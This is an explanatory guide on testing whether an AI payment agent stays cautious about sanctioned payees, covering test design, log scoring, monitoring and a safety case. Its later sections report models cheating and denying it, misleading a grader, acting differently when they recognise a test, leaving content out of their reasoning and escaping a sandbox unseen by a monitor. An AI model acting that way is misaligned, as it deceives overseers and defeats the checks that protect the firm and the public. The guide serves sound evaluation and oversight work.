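The firm should find out why the agent paid the prohibited payee and write new test cases with the same cause. For example, if the agent overlooked an owner because two records spelled the name differently, the new cases should include other spellings and other owners. The firm should also add the failed case to the invoices it reruns after every change. But to measure the new miss rate, it needs prohibited payees that the developer has not seen.

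Even fresh tests become misleading if the firm repeats them until the agent passes one. An agent whose miss rate stays at 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing each 600-case test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. A firm that expects to need up to five rounds should require about 920 cases without a miss in each, which keeps the total chance of approving such an agent below 5%.

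## Testing whether the caution is a stable disposition

An agent can pass a test on 600 prohibited payees without weighing error costs. It might hold every invoice that mentions Iran or a shell company. It would then catch all the test cases that use those words but pay a blocked supplier whose papers contain neither. It might also refuse too readily. The firm needs an agent that stays cautious on invoices unlike those in the test, and a low failure count is weak evidence that it will.

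Current agents may not adjust their caution to the consequences. In the AgentAbstain tests, Liu and colleagues found that models abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only involved getting information. Models that weighed the consequences should have been more careful before making a change.

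### Changing only the costs

The firm should begin with cases in which the evidence stays the same and only the costs change. Suppose a screening report puts the chance that a supplier is prohibited at 1 in 5,000, and a review costs $20. If a prohibited payment costs $20,000, paying has an expected cost of $4, so the agent should pay without a review. If it costs $400,000, the expected cost is $80, and the agent should ask for a review. Its choice should change at $100,000, where the expected cost equals the cost of a review.

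Running the case at a dozen costs on either side of $100,000 shows where the agent's choice changes. An agent that keeps paying without review until the cost reaches $1 million accepts an expected loss of almost $200 to save a $20 review. Each version needs a new conversation so that the agent cannot see which number has changed. It also needs several runs because the agent's answers may vary.

Multiplying the costs of a prohibited payment, a refusal and a review by ten should not change the agent's choices, because only the ratios between them matter. If the agent becomes more cautious, it is reacting to the size of the numbers. The hard limits should also hold whatever cost the firm assigns to a violation. If the account number is on OFAC's list, the agent should refuse even when the instructions put that cost at $1. An agent that makes the payment is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law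 only when doing so is profitable.

Real invoices don't include a probability, so the firm also needs cases that contain only the evidence. It can ask for the agent's estimate in a separate conversation that doesn't mention costs, as Yamin and colleagues did. It can then add the costs and check that the estimate stays the same and that the action follows from it. If ordinary software applies the threshold, the firm only has to check the estimate. Most of these cases should lie well away from the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 20,000, an agent whose estimate varies between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 30,000 will sometimes pay and sometimes ask for a review, and this inconsistency alone doesn't show that it ignores costs.

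### Near-identical pairs

The next step is to pair each case for refusal with a case for payment that differs in one fact. For example, both files might contain a news report that a listed person has bought a company with the supplier's name. In one file, a reviewer has confirmed that the report is about this supplier, and in the other, that it is about an unrelated company. The alarming words are the same in both, so an agent that reacts only to them will get one case wrong. As in AgentAbstain, the agent should earn credit only if it handles both correctly.

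The pairs should cover different kinds of doubt, because success with one kind is weak evidence of success with another. The models in AgentAbstain handled 67% of pairs correctly when the reason to stop was a missing tool, but only 28% when it was conflicting evidence. An agent checking a supplier with a hidden owner is more likely to encounter conflicting records than a missing tool.

### New wording, longer tasks and real tool calls

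The firm should then present the same cases in other forms. Dhoot and colleagues did this with their risk-averse models by placing the choice inside a larger piece of work, requiring a tool call, replacing numerical odds with words such as "unlikely", and removing the list of options. With the best character training, the two Qwen models made the recommended choice in 90% and 95% of these cases. With training on worked answers or on pairs of better and worse answers, they did so in 46 to 57%. When the list of options was missing, models trained by these two methods often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble. But on the Gemma models, the two methods worked as well as character training or better.

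For the paying agent, one long version could be a month-end task with 60 invoices, in which the agent reads about a change of ownership 20 steps before it reaches the supplier's invoice. Verbal odds are less useful here, because "very unlikely" could mean 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000, which call for different actions. Verbal odds still work for testing cases where the right action is obvious.

In at least some test cases, the agent should have to call a copy of the payment program that cannot move money, because a model that writes "I would send this to review" has not shown that it would do so with the payment program available.

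### Scoring the payment log

The score should come from the log of commit steps, not from the agent's account of what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), published by the news site The Next Web, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

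A person who reads only the agent's account can be misled. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher describes skimming runs that an automated grader had flagged as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations made the grader look faulty, but a closer look showed that the numbers in them differed from those in the model's code.

The log should also show that a doubtful invoice reached somebody. In 17.8% of the AgentAbstain runs that called for abstention, the agent did not take the critical action, but it neither refused clearly nor asked a question. Because an invoice handled this way may sit unpaid without anyone knowing why, the firm should count such a case as a failure, though a less serious one than a prohibited payment.

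### Three agents with the same failure count

The invented results below show how many invoices each agent paid out of 100 of each kind. A review costs $20 throughout.

| Case | Right action | Weighs costs | Ignores costs | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known prohibited payee | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawful half of a pair | Pay | 96 | 95 | 0 |
| Risk of 1 in 5,000, violation costs $20,000 | Pay | 97 | 3 | 0 |
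| Risk of 1 in 5,000, violation costs $400,000 | Review | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Risk of 1 in 50,000, violation costs $400,000 | Pay | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Risk of 1 in 50,000, violation costs $10 million | Review | 4 | 96 | 0 |

All three agents have a perfect record on prohibited payees. The agent that refuses everything fails on the lawful halves of the pairs, but the agent that ignores costs passes those too. Its fault appears only when the cost changes and the risk stays the same.

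The agent that ignores costs behaves almost exactly like the well-tuned one at the firm's current costs, because its fixed threshold happens to be right for them. Suppose the cost of a violation then rises to $10 million because the firm's bank threatens to close its accounts after another violation. On 10,000 invoices, each with a 1 in 50,000 risk of a violation, the fixed-threshold agent would accept an expected loss of about $2 million to avoid $200,000 of reviews.

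A hundred cases of each kind are enough to distinguish 3 payments from 97, but too few to show that the miss rate is below 0.5%. Showing that still requires the much larger test on prohibited payees.

### Models that recognise a test

The main threat to all these tests is that the agent may recognise them and behave differently. Peralice tested this on Fable 5.2 with a honeypot, a task that contains a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The fall for Fable 5.2 is large, but Peralice calls the work tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison used a single environment.

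The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. By December 2026, OpenAI had reported that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

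Unrealistic data and tool responses can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. Anthropic announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 that a new version of Petri, its automated auditing tool, had more realistic scenarios for this reason. In a payment test, the number of suspicious suppliers can be an even plainer sign. Prohibited payees are so rare among real invoices that an agent that sees 600 suspicious suppliers in a row has good reason to think none of them is real.

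The firm can hide the test cases among real invoices and use software to block their payment. If test cases make up 1% of the invoices, running 600 of them would take between three and four months. The agent has to process the real invoices anyway, so the main drawback is the wait. If the agent handles each invoice in a new conversation, it can't see the mix of real and test invoices, but each test case must still look real on its own, including its invoice number, bank details and correspondence.

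The firm can also measure how much recognising a test would change the agent's behaviour by running the same cases with and without a line that announces a test. Prohibited payments are too rare for this comparison, so the firm should count how many doubtful invoices the agent sends to review. If the agent reviews 95% of them with the line and 80% without it, 200 cases in each group are enough to detect the difference. The firm should then rely on the lower rate. If the two rates are equal, the test is more credible, but the agent may have recognised it even without the line.

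### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

A firm might hope to catch such behaviour by reading the agent's written reasoning. AISI uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where agents may work.

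According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often they omit content this way in ordinary use.

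In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which are excluded from the 45%, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

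Weighing an invoice probably takes much less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, so an agent could reach its decision without writing down the real reason. Reasoning that looks fine is therefore weak evidence of a sound disposition. Reasoning that reveals a fault is still useful, and the firm should keep it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual practice of having one model review another's actions and reasoning. Payments are easier to check than open-ended computer tasks because every payment passes through one program that can compare it with the firm's records.

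### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer questions that have no reliable answer. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. The researchers defined a margin:

margin = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention

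A positive margin means the model is inclined to answer. Across ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched the model's later behavior in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that they should abstain, but it was still positive for 27% of those questions. The researchers switched parts of each model on and off and traced the decision to typically about 5% of its components. The components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

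Strengthening the components that favour abstaining reduced wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. So the change mostly made the models more reluctant to answer, rather than better at telling which questions were answerable. A small classifier using these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%.

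This helps explain how an agent can register a warning sign and pay anyway, but it doesn't give the firm a reliable test. The questions were about facts and documents, not payees, and the classifier was wrong almost a fifth of the time, far from a 0.5% miss rate. Reading the components also requires the model's weights, and even a firm that has them should use the classifier only to add holds.

The developers of the largest models are cautious too. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team explains that it now concentrates on work with nearer-term safety uses, partly because models may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Anthropic already builds monitors for deployed models on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

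### What formal proof can cover

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification for every possible input. Tests can only sample those inputs. The technique suits the payment program, which is small and has exact rules. For a list of forbidden accounts L and an hourly spending cap, the firm could prove that, for every request r and every state s of the program,

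if the program pays r, then account(r) is not in L, and paid(s) + amount(r) ≤ cap,

where paid(s) is the total already paid that hour. Other suitable properties are that no payment goes out on a lapsed approval and that the model can add a hold but never remove one. Such proofs used to demand a great deal of specialist work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page now lists research under a title announcing that language models are making verification feasible at a much larger scale.

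A proof covers only what its specification describes. A proof about Knight Capital's unconnected limit, for example, would not have stopped any orders. The specification has to cover the whole path from the agent's request to the bank, and the inputs have to be correct. TradeStation's location check could have passed such a proof while reading the wrong address.

No comparable proof can cover the model's judgement about a payee. Whether a blocked person secretly owns the supplier depends on facts outside the computer, and nobody can write an exact rule for inferring those facts from invoices, registries and news reports.

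### Retesting and monitoring in use

The results apply only to the version the firm tested. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted very differently to the line about a benchmark, so even a small version change calls for new tests. Newer models aren't always more careful. In AgentAbstain, later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at carrying out tasks than earlier ones but worse at abstaining.

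After any change to the model, prompt or tools, the firm should rerun the cost variations, the pairs and its past failures. If they show a problem, it should keep the old version. Otherwise, the new version can process real invoices for a few weeks without the power to pay, while the old one stays in use. The firm handles about 3,850 invoices a week, so if the two versions disagree on 0.5% of them, a person has about 19 to examine each week. A new model also needs a fresh test on prohibited payees. If the firm rents its model, the contract should require notice of updates and let the firm stay on the old version until the tests are finished.

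Once the agent is in use, the firm should watch figures that change before anyone discovers a violation. In the earlier screening example, about 10% of invoices go to review, or 385 in an average week. The weekly number would usually vary by chance between about 350 and 420. A week with only 300 reviews would therefore warrant an investigation, even if nobody had found a prohibited payment. The firm should also track the share of hidden test cases that the agent misses and how much of the yearly risk budget it has used. When OFAC adds a name to its list, the firm should check past payees as well as pending ones, since a new listing can reveal a connection that the agent overlooked.

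### Building a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. The firm's safety case needs evidence from all three. Its main claim could be that the agent, with its checks in place, will make no more than 0.1 prohibited payments a year on average, while keeping reviews and refusals at an acceptable level.

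| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the payment program | Access records and attempts to bypass it | Someone gives the agent bank credentials |
| The program enforces the hard limits | Formal proof and tests of the live system | An outdated list or a gap in the specification |
| No more than 0.5% of prohibited payees get through | At least 600 fresh cases without a miss | Unrealistic cases, or an agent that recognises them |
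| The agent's caution follows the costs | Cost variations, pairs and changes of format | An update to the model or its instructions |
| Staff will notice if performance declines | Hidden test cases and trial alarms | Nobody reads the alerts |

The overall argument is only as strong as the weakest claim it needs. Here that is the 0.5% miss rate, because it depends on how well invented cases represent hidden owners. More proofs about the payment program would not make up for that weakness. Someone who didn't build the agent should look for flaws in the argument, and the document should name the person who can stop payments and the results that would require stopping them.

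If the evidence supports only a 2% miss rate instead of the original claim, the firm should expect up to 0.4 prohibited payments a year, at a cost of about $160,000. Its managers would then have to pay for more reviews, give the agent fewer invoices or openly accept a larger risk budget.
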